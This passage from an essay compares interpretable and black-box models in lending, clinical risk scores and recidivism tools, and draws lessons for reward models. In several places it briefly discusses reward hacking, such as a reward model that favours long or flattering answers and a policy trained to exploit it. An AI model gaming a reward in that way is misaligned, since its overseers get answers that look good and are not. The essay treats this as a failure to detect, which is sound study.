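The Spanish bank BBVA also reported an accuracy gap, but on weak evidence. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) found that boosted trees predicted defaults on 1,328 Mexican mortgages with 79% accuracy. Logistic regression reached 72% on the raw data and 77% after analysts built better features. But 77% of the borrowers repaid, so predicting that everyone would repay would be as accurate as the analysts' model.

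These results support a weaker claim than Rudin's. Readable models can match black boxes when someone has already found good features. When there are hundreds of raw features, complex models can gain several points of AUC over a simple baseline. Nobody has shown how much of that gain a carefully built readable model would recover.

### Can tools find the reasons for a refusal?

Lenders who want the extra accuracy of a complex model have to find a way to explain it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some lenders limit a model's complexity from the start, some explain the model afterwards, and some do both. To test explanation after the fact, Blattner and colleagues took 3,000 applicants whom their XGBoost model would have refused and used a range of commercial and open-source tools to identify four features behind each refusal.

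Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four features. If the model approved the match, something other than those features must have mattered. In the other, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favor where possible, and checked whether the model approved. The table gives averages for the complex models.

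| How the four features were chosen | Matched applicants approved | Refused applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values towards refusal | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

SHAP did well on the matching test, and LIME was barely better than chance. Small choices in how SHAP was used made a large difference. Some tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so they could list a feature that had counted in the applicant's favor as a reason for refusal. The worst of these tools found approved matches 24% of the time.

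These results are better than Rudin's objections suggest, and the disagreement problem was also milder. The good tools often picked different features, but most of the conflict disappeared once the researchers grouped related ones. One tool might pick payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but both count as "mortgage delinquency". The matching test still can't fully separate a cause from its correlates, since people who match on one feature tend to match on related ones. The second test helps because changing the features that SHAP picked lowered the predicted risk more than changing their closest correlates did.

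Changing the four features that the best tool identified won approval for only 15% of refused applicants. When a model uses hundreds of features, each has so little weight that four of them seldom determine a decision. The tool's reasons can therefore be accurate but leave most of the decision unexplained.

Finding the important features also did little to help repair a model. When the researchers dropped the features that tools linked to racial disparities, accuracy fell and the disparities hardly changed. Automated searches that trained models for both accuracy and smaller disparities worked much better. Deleting whatever an explanation flags may therefore fail to fix a reward model, though the study did not test whether a model built to be interpretable would have been easier to repair.

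### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the standard, which requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Blattner and colleagues explain that lenders don't have to disclose their decision rules and that regulators discourage listing more than four reasons.

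The rules leave the method open, so a lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed. This choice can change the main reason it reports, even if the model is readable. Suppose an applicant loses 30 points for a short credit history and 25 for debt, compared with the average applicant. If people who only just pass lose 20 and 5, then compared with them she loses 10 for her history and 20 for her debt. Her main reason changes from credit history to debt, and the lender could lawfully report either.

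The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once explained what this meant for algorithms. In a 2022 circular, it warned lenders that they could not excuse noncompliance by saying their technology was too opaque to understand (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). It allowed post-hoc methods but reminded lenders to validate their accuracy. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when the listed reasons didn't fit.

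The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Its grounds included cutting back on enforcement and the view that non-binding guidance creates no rights, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. Lenders must still give notice of their reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, but the main changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants, and special credit programs, not the notice of reasons. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms. This may be a mix-up with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and message.

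In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people turned away after an automated credit check are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The case, C-203/22, arose when a mobile phone operator in Austria rejected a customer after such a check. The court held that giving people a complex formula would not be enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

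The EU's AI Act adds duties for credit scoring, which it classifies as high-risk. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for lenders to interpret their output, and people seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of its main elements. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

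These laws require lenders to give accurate or intelligible reasons, but not to use an inherently interpretable model. A lender with a black box can comply if it has good grounds for believing its explanations. An interpretable model makes the American standard easier to meet, because the lender can take the factors directly from the calculation. It doesn't automatically meet the European standard, because an applicant may not understand the formula even if it is published.

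American lending laws require lenders to explain why they rejected an applicant, but not why they approved one. A reward model's developer would need to explain high scores, because reward hacking consists of undeserved ones, which are equivalent to bad loans that a lender approved.

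## What do clinical risk scores show?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Several of its models wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. A hospital that relied on these models would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

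### Asthma and pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain how this happened. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The models learned the low death rate but not the reason for it. Without that treatment, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous.

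The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers found the asthma error in a less accurate system with readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to lower risk. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the same thing. They could have repaired this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and the networks would have recommended sending them home too. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

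Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a more flexible readable model, a generalized additive model with a few interactions:

log-odds of death = b + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here b is a constant and the x's are 46 features, such as age and temperature. Each fi is a curve on a graph, and each fij is a heat map for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case with only straight lines and no pairs. The final model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so it consists of 56 graphs. If a patient's terms are all zero, the log-odds are about −2.2, which is a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. Together they raise the log-odds to at least −0.85, which is a risk of about 30%.

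The asthma graph again showed lower risk, but an expert can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract on this work, nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no rule about it. A readable model trained alongside a black box can therefore reveal only some of what the black box has learned.

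The additive model was also accurate. The table gives AUCs for predicting pneumonia deaths and, in a second and much larger task, which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

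The table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues report that these networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them level with the additive model.

The readmission model is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to work through. Caruana and colleagues therefore read it one patient at a time, starting with the terms that added most to that patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top terms were counts of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. This method works well for checking a prediction that someone already doubts, but it is unlikely to reveal an error like the one about asthma unless the reader happens to pick the right patient.

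### A true pattern in the wrong use

The data did contain the asthma pattern. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Testing on held-out patients wouldn't have exposed the problem. Those patients had also received the usual care, so the asthma term would have appeared correct in the test, and repairing it could have lowered the measured accuracy.

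A reward model that has learned to reward length instead of thoroughness makes the same kind of error as a risk score that rates patients with asthma as low risk because the care they received kept them alive. Length will also predict preferences in held-out pairs, so testing on them won't reveal the error. Both correlations fail once people act on the scores. The hospital sends patients with asthma home without that care, and the policy learns to write long answers with little in them.

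*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair, which is to add a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retrain the model. For example, if the records showed how intensively each patient was treated, the model could attribute the lower risk to the treatment instead of the asthma. Doctors deciding on admission would then ask for the predicted risk without intensive treatment. A developer could similarly give a reward model a separate term for length and drop that term when scoring responses. But this only helps with proxies that someone has already thought of.

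The case is somewhat weaker evidence for readable models than it first appears. Doctors spotted the asthma error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, but other oddities were harder to judge. The predicted risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, and doctors treating the very old differently might explain the second, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out flaws in the model. A simple post-hoc test would probably have found the asthma error too. The neural networks also had named inputs, so anyone could have switched asthma on and off in the patients' records and compared the predicted risks. Repeating that for 46 features is not much work. Neither the graphs nor this test would work on raw text, which has no list of named features.

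### Learning a points score

Many doctors use a score they can add up in their heads. Usually a panel of experts picks the points, or statisticians fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Rounding can damage the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model with two large weights, 5.3 and 6.1, and many weights of about 0.3 or less. Rounding turns the large weights into 5 and 6 and the rest into zeros, which discards the small weights' combined contribution.

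RiskSLIM, a method that Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed, searches for whole-number points directly. It minimizes

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yi si)) + C × (number of features used)

where n is the number of patients, si is patient i's total score including a constant, and yi is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the same penalty that trains a reward model on preference pairs, with one patient's score in place of the difference between two responses' scores. C sets the price of each feature, as λ does in Rudin's usual method.

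With 87 features and between −5 and 5 points for each, there are 11^87 possible scores, or more than 10^90. RiskSLIM can avoid trying them all because the penalty is bowl-shaped. A flat plane that touches a bowl at one point lies below the bowl everywhere else, so a set of such planes gives a quick lower limit on the penalty over a whole region of possible scores. If that limit is higher than the penalty of the best score found so far, RiskSLIM discards the region. Otherwise, it splits the region and continues. Once no regions remain, the best score found is provably the best one on the training data. If that score still predicts badly, the developers know that their restrictions are too tight, whereas with rounding they could not tell whether the restrictions or the rounding caused the bad predictions.

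Developers can also impose rules on a model. Ustun and Rudin built a seizure score with doctors who insisted that a history of seizures must never lower the predicted risk. A similar rule about asthma, set before training, would have prevented the pneumonia error. But someone would have had to suspect a problem with asthma beforehand, which isn't necessary when reading the finished model.

### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

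Patients with brain injuries can have seizures that show no outward sign and appear only on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous EEG monitoring is expensive, so hospitals need to know who needs it. Ustun and Rudin's data came from 5,427 recordings at 41 hospitals, and a seizure followed within 24 hours in 12.5% of them. RiskSLIM produced a score with six items, and its name, 2HELPS2B, helps doctors remember them:

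| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A periodic or rhythmic EEG pattern faster than 2 hertz | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Any of three patterns known as LPD, LRDA and BIPD | 1 |
| One of those three with fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top | 1 |
| A previous seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

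The published risks follow the formula 1/(1 + exp(3 − total)). A patient with a previous seizure and sporadic discharges has a total of 2, so the predicted risk is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 27%. The score had an AUC of 0.819. The doctors later asked for a version that had at most four items and obeyed a longer list of rules, and the AUC fell to 0.801. Scores that were built by rounding and obeyed the same rules reached about 0.75.

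*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the original version on the records of 2,111 new patients at six centers. The table compares the predicted risk with the share of patients who had a seizure.

| Total points | Predicted | Original patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
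| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

For new patients with at least one point, the predictions were two to seven percentage points too low. That is a good result for a sum a doctor can do at the bedside, and the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.804. Struck and colleagues also calculated the score from the first hour of recording alone. Patients with no points had a 3.1% chance of a seizure over the next three days, so the researchers recommend stopping the recording after that hour. They recommend 12 hours of recording for patients with one point and at least 24 for everyone else.

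The arithmetic is easy to follow, but a neurologist must first find the patterns in the raw recording, which takes extensive training. A rubric has the same structure, except that a language model does the neurologist's job. Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with logistic regression and other methods of building a points score, so their results don't show whether a neural network working from the raw recording would predict seizures better.

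Hospitals have since used the score to shorten monitoring. *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a Duke news item by Kingery, reports that after a year at two hospitals, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%, saving $6.1 million. The item gives no figures on deaths to support its title, and a Swiss randomized trial of 364 patients gives some reason to doubt it. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* reports that mortality at six months in the trial was similar whether patients had continuous monitoring or just two 20-minute recordings. An investigator at the University of North Carolina told VJNeurology that the score had reduced monitoring of low-risk patients with no significant change in the incidence of seizures.

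Doctors don't always follow even a simple score. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added 2HELPS2B and its recommended monitoring time to EEG reports at three Texas campuses. Average monitoring for patients with no points fell from 22.4 hours to 16.4, but the recommended time was one hour. Some of the longest recordings were of patients who had had a cardiac arrest, where doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery, which the score was not designed to do. All 18 adults who had seizures after the change had scored above 2, which is reassuring, though the study was small.

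### When complex models predict better

Rudin and colleagues claim that simple models predict about as well as complex ones on structured data. As evidence, they cite a 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which compared logistic regression with machine learning in clinical prediction and found no overall benefit from machine learning.

The readmission results are a partial exception, because boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.03 AUC on data with 3,956 features per patient, but the additive model recovered nearly all of that gain. The lending studies lacked this comparison, which supports Rudin's position if a model with thousands of terms still counts as readable. Letting the data shape the additive model's curves also helped. When Caruana and colleagues replaced exact ages and lab values in the pneumonia data with ranges that medical experts had chosen, the model's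 AUC dropped by about 0.01.

Newer methods have weakened the claim that neural networks offer no advantage on tabular data. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on a huge number of artificial tables and found that it beat well-tuned boosted trees on small real datasets. They used a general benchmark, so their result is little evidence of how a carefully built clinical score would compare. Complex models have the clearest advantage on scans and on the free text in health records, and reward models also score free text.

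A model of any type may be less accurate in use than in its developer's own tests. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It ranked patients much less accurately than Epic had reported and missed most cases of sepsis. The model was a form of logistic regression, so it was a black box only because Epic kept it secret. Publishing the formula might have helped outsiders find the problem sooner, but they would still have needed patient data to measure how inaccurate the model was.

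### Trials instead of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, are as skeptical of post-hoc explanations as Rudin is. They doubt that doctors can use such explanations to judge whether to trust a particular prediction, and they recommend rigorously validating black-box models instead of switching to interpretable ones.

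The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, drawing on the history of medicine. As with aspirin, doctors prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, without knowing exactly why. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. On this view, requiring an explanation of how an accurate model works holds it to a standard that many good treatments would fail.

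London is right about treatments, but a drug trial tests what happens when doctors give the drug. Most validation of prediction models, including the test of 2HELPS2B on 2,111 patients, compares predictions with records of what has already happened. The pneumonia networks would have passed that check. To meet London's standard, the researchers would have had to let the networks influence admissions and count the deaths. They were planning a clinical trial but left the networks out because a hidden error might have killed someone. Drug developers face the same problem, so they run safety tests before giving a new compound to patients. Reading a model can serve as such a test, but a trial is still necessary afterwards.

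### What validation would require of a reward model

Testing a reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs is like checking a risk score against old records. The equivalent of a clinical trial is to train a policy on the reward model and then measure the policy's behavior with something other than that reward. Unlike doctors, developers can run this trial on a policy that is never released to users and delete the policy if it behaves badly, so the strongest reason for keeping the pneumonia networks out of a trial mostly doesn't apply.

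In such a trial, developers would need to train a policy for at least as long as they plan to in the real run, with the same KL penalty and the same mix of other rewards. A reward model that produces a good policy after 100 updates may produce a bad one after 1,000, just as a drug can be safe at one dose and toxic at ten times that dose. Developers would also need to repeat the trial after any major change.

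They would also need to check the scores level by level, as Struck and colleagues did. If a reward model scores one response 2 points above another, people should prefer the first about 88% of the time. This must hold among the highest-scoring responses the trained policy writes. An average over ordinary responses could easily hide a failure there.

Testing for rare faults requires very large samples. To be 95% confident that a policy gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, testers would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen responses and find no dangerous advice. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of prompts they had sampled. Reading a rubric and noticing that no criterion covers drug doses takes much less work.

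The hardest part of a trial is choosing what to measure. Death is an unambiguous outcome, so a trial of the pneumonia networks would eventually have exposed the asthma error. The quality of an answer is usually a matter of judgment, and the people who judge the trained policy may share the weaknesses of those who labeled the preference pairs. If both groups like confident answers that agree with them, a reward model that encourages flattery will pass its trial. Developers can reduce this risk by measuring outcomes that don't depend on judgment, such as whether a recommended dose matches official guidance, but many chatbot requests have no such outcome.

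## What do recidivism tools show?

American courts use statistical scores to help decide whom to release before trial and whom to parole. These scores estimate the chance of recidivism, meaning a new arrest or conviction. Rudin's case against black boxes relies heavily on a score called COMPAS and on a dispute over whether it was racially biased.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed the recidivism tool COMPAS in 2004. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's fact sheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, the tool has 137 items on subjects such as criminal history, work, family and attitudes. Defendants get a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

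In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who had four juvenile misdemeanors, scored 8 and did not reoffend. Vernon Prater, who had committed two armed robberies, scored 3 and went on to commit grand theft. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters then obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years:

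| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the first two rows. Defenders of a score like this usually point to the last row, where a rating corresponds to roughly the same risk for both groups. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. When the rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards, because the group with more rearrests will have more high scores, including more wrong ones. Publishing the formula would not have settled this part of the dispute, since anyone can calculate all three rows from the scores and the arrest records.

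Whether COMPAS treated race itself as a sign of risk is a separate question, and to answer it someone has to know the formula.

### An imitation that uses race

ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 Florida defendants, the same data that Slack and colleagues later used to fool LIME and SHAP. The regression used race, sex, age, prior offenses, charge severity, and whether the person was rearrested to predict who would get a medium or high score. With the other factors held fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score.

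Rudin treats ProPublica's regression as a post-hoc explanation of COMPAS, and objects that a model that imitates another can use race even if the original doesn't. The regression had only three age groups, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. If COMPAS gives younger defendants in that group higher scores, and the black defendants in the group are younger on average, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

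In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. They reasoned that people with no record before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the lowest scores at each age should show the contribution of age alone. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave a formula that multiplied age by a weight, which would produce a straight line, but the line in the data was curved. When they subtracted this curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

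They could say only "not necessarily" because they had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use that are used in the general score, and those items may well correlate with race. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was only an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that it was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily take it literally, as they themselves had.

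Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed ProPublica's report in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. But much of the report survives Rudin's objection. The gap in error rates doesn't depend on the regression, and in describing its method ProPublica wrote only that race was "quite predictive of a higher score", which could be true whatever the formula contains. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that COMPAS uses race. Someone who explains a reward model by fitting its scores to a few measured features could make the same mistake. If those features include length but not thoroughness, the fit will attribute the effects of both to length.

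### Secret or complicated?

Northpointe also objected to descriptions of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. In equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company explained that most of the items assess a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. It counted six inputs to the risk assessment. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violent recidivism score uses at most 26 of the items. The figures of six and 26 are probably compatible, because the formula combines age with several subscales, each built from several items, and the company may count a subscale as one input.

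Rudin's objection about typing errors is weaker with 26 items instead of 130. At the same 1% error rate per item, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 73% to about 23%.

COMPAS is therefore a fairly small model. Rudin writes that it would count as interpretable if the company published it, so, like Epic's sepsis model, it is a black box only because it is secret. Northpointe accused Rudin and her colleagues of conflating secrecy with complexity. The researchers replied that a model is secret if people don't know the function it computes, however simple that function is. That is true, but secrecy and complexity need different remedies.

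Publishing a model solves the problem of secrecy. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to Rudin and her colleagues, describes how a parole board turned down a Mr. Rodríguez on the basis of a miscalculated COMPAS score. With the formula, someone in his position could recalculate the score. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, says that every agency using the tool already has full access to the scoring rules, but this doesn't help defendants. In Wisconsin, the report that a court receives before sentencing must include a warning that the company keeps the weights secret. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to publish its model under a patent.

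The COMPAS affair is good evidence that secrecy causes confusion and prevents people from correcting errors, but it provides little evidence about models that are too complicated to read even when nothing is hidden. Anyone can download Skywork's reward models, for example, but having the weights doesn't make the models readable.

### Three rules that match COMPAS

Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with a much simpler model is more relevant to complexity. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced this model from the Broward County data:

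1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS uses Rudin's usual trade-off between errors and model size, and it found the best rule list in under a minute. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on these data, with similar false positive and false negative rates.

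A reader can quickly find something odd in the list. The model predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offenses, because she meets none of the rules, but it predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offenses, because she meets the second rule. There may be no good reason for this difference. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using the list, and they point out that people can criticize it because they can see what it computes.

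When another study found that a model with two factors predicted about as well as COMPAS, equivant took the result as further confirmation that its tool met the accepted standard for risk assessments, an AUC of 0.70. It also suspected that the researchers had tested the two-factor model on the data they used to build it. But even if COMPAS predicts respectably, courts have little reason to pay for a secret score when a free, readable one does as well.

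### Twelve prediction problems

A test on one county and one outcome is narrow. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) ran a broader one in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, using records of 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of recidivism (general, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanor) over both six months and two years, for twelve prediction problems in all. Their interpretable methods included RiskSLIM, which searches for a scoring system with whole-number points, and the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

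The table shows how far apart the best interpretable and best black-box models were, in points of AUC (one point is 0.01).

| | Two-year problems | Six-month problems |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Kentucky | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

The Florida result is weaker evidence than it appears because Wang and colleagues classed linear models with many terms as black boxes. A linear model was the best black box, or tied for best, on four of the six two-year problems, so much of the comparison is between longer and shorter linear models. Kentucky is a better test because boosted trees were the best black box on every problem there, yet they finished less than one point ahead of the interpretable models on the two-year problems.

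The simplest models in the study fit on an index card. RiskSLIM's table for general recidivism in Florida over two years has three lines:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanor charges | 1 |
| Any charge within the last three years | 1 |

The predicted probability of a new charge is 1/(1 + exp(2 − score)), which is 0.12 for someone with no points, 0.27 with one, 0.50 with two and 0.73 with three. The Kentucky table uses the same formula but counts only prior arrests. It gives one point for at least two arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five.

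In Kentucky, the interpretable models that nearly matched the black boxes were larger than these short tables. On general recidivism over two years, RiskSLIM's table had an AUC of about 0.71 among men and 0.70 among women, while the additive model reached about 0.75 for both. The Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a public points score that Kentucky's courts already used, also did slightly better than the table. A model with 28 thresholds on 14 features performed about as well as the additive model. A judge could look through its 14 small graphs but could not add them up mentally. In Kentucky, then, a model could be readable with almost no loss of accuracy, but making it short enough to memorize lowered its AUC by about 0.04.

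### What a readable formula left unsolved

Wang and colleagues also trained models in one place and tested them in the other. On general recidivism over two years, the interpretable models trained in Florida lost between 4.6 and 12 points of AUC when they moved to Kentucky, and the black boxes lost between 5.1 and 8.6. Comparing the two points tables gives a clue to the reason. Age matters in the Florida table and is missing from the Kentucky one, and recidivism peaked before 30 in Broward County but in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky. Someone who had only the Florida table could not have known this. (Part of the loss may also come from the labels, since the researchers counted any new charge in Florida but only charges that led to convictions in Kentucky.)

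A readable formula also doesn't show whether it predicts the right outcome. Courts care about new crimes, but the data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that even arrests for violent crime are a racially uneven measure of offending. Prior arrests, which the models use as inputs, have the same problem. The paper quotes a former public defender in New Orleans, who found that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man but told her little about a black man, because the police arrested black men for trivial things all the time. A model that gives a point for each threshold of prior arrests treats the two men alike. Counting only convictions removes some of the bad arrests, but convictions still depend on whom the police arrest.

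A reader of the Kentucky table can see that it consists entirely of arrests and object to that, but the table can't show how far arrests diverge from crimes. Preference labels have the same problem. A readable reward model may show that confident wording raises the score without showing whether the confident answers were correct.

Even with a good formula, the outcome depends on how people use it. Kentucky's judges applied the Arnold score differently from county to county. Within a county, it increased the release of black and white defendants by similar amounts, but across the state white defendants appeared to benefit more. Bao and colleagues note that local officials choose which scores count as high risk, and that the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across different tools. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that the scores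 therefore create new opportunities for discretion instead of removing it. A reward model leaves less room for discretion because the optimizer applies every score exactly as given. This makes the outcome more consistent, but there is no judge to overrule a score that looks absurd.

Bao and colleagues think researchers should stop treating the COMPAS data as a standard benchmark. Besides the problems with arrests, the follow-up periods differed between people who were rearrested and people who were not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this mistake raised the two-year recidivism rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica reported. Still, a tie between two models on data like these may show little more than that they are equally good at predicting who gets arrested in one Florida county.

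### Does low predictability explain the ties?

Recidivism is hard to predict. In ProPublica's analysis, COMPAS's ten-point scores correctly ranked a defendant who reoffended above one who did not about 66% of the time. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on chance and on events after the score, such as finding a job, so even a perfect model of the available data would make many mistakes. Complex models therefore have little room to outperform simple ones. This fits the earlier argument that noisy outcomes tend to come with large Rashomon sets, in which a simple model is easier to find.

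Noise can't fully explain why simple models do as well as complex ones. It limits how well the best model can do, but a simple model could still fall far short of that limit unless the remaining pattern is also simple. In the Florida data, much of that pattern comes down to being young and having a long record. Low predictability isn't necessary either. Pneumonia deaths were much easier to predict than rearrests, and the additive model still kept up with the black boxes.

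A study of parole in Georgia did find a trade-off. Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, used records of 25,835 people, 58% of whom reoffended within three years. The data were richer than Kentucky's, with 62 inputs that included drug tests and how much of their time on parole people had spent in work. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.81. The better of the two interpretable models, a linear one, reached 0.77, and a decision tree reached 0.74. (A neural network managed only 0.76.)

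Ingram and colleagues tried only those two interpretable models, and their tree had 64 endpoints, too many to print in the paper. They did not try an additive model with curves, which had closed nearly all of a similar gap in the hospital readmission data. The four-point gap therefore shows only how much worse a plain linear model did, and a better interpretable model might have narrowed it. Even so, a gap appeared once the models had more to learn from than age and criminal record.

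Preference labels are noisy too, but the pattern they reflect is much more complicated than "young, with a long record". People may prefer one proof to another because the other has a single wrong line in the middle, and a points table can't detect that error on its own.

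## How can a reward model be built so that its score can be read?

Readable reward models calculate the reward from named quantities, using rules or a formula that a person can follow. A points table can't find the wrong line in a proof, for example, but it can use a correctness score from another source. The models differ mainly in where the quantities come from, since some can be measured directly, such as altitude with an altimeter, while a neural network has to estimate others, such as whether an answer is honest.

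### Reward trees for flying a jet

A reward tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Each path through the rules ends at a leaf, which gives a reward. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues argue in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) that the reward should be readable because people who can't interpret the objective have almost no way to work out why a policy learned its behaviour.

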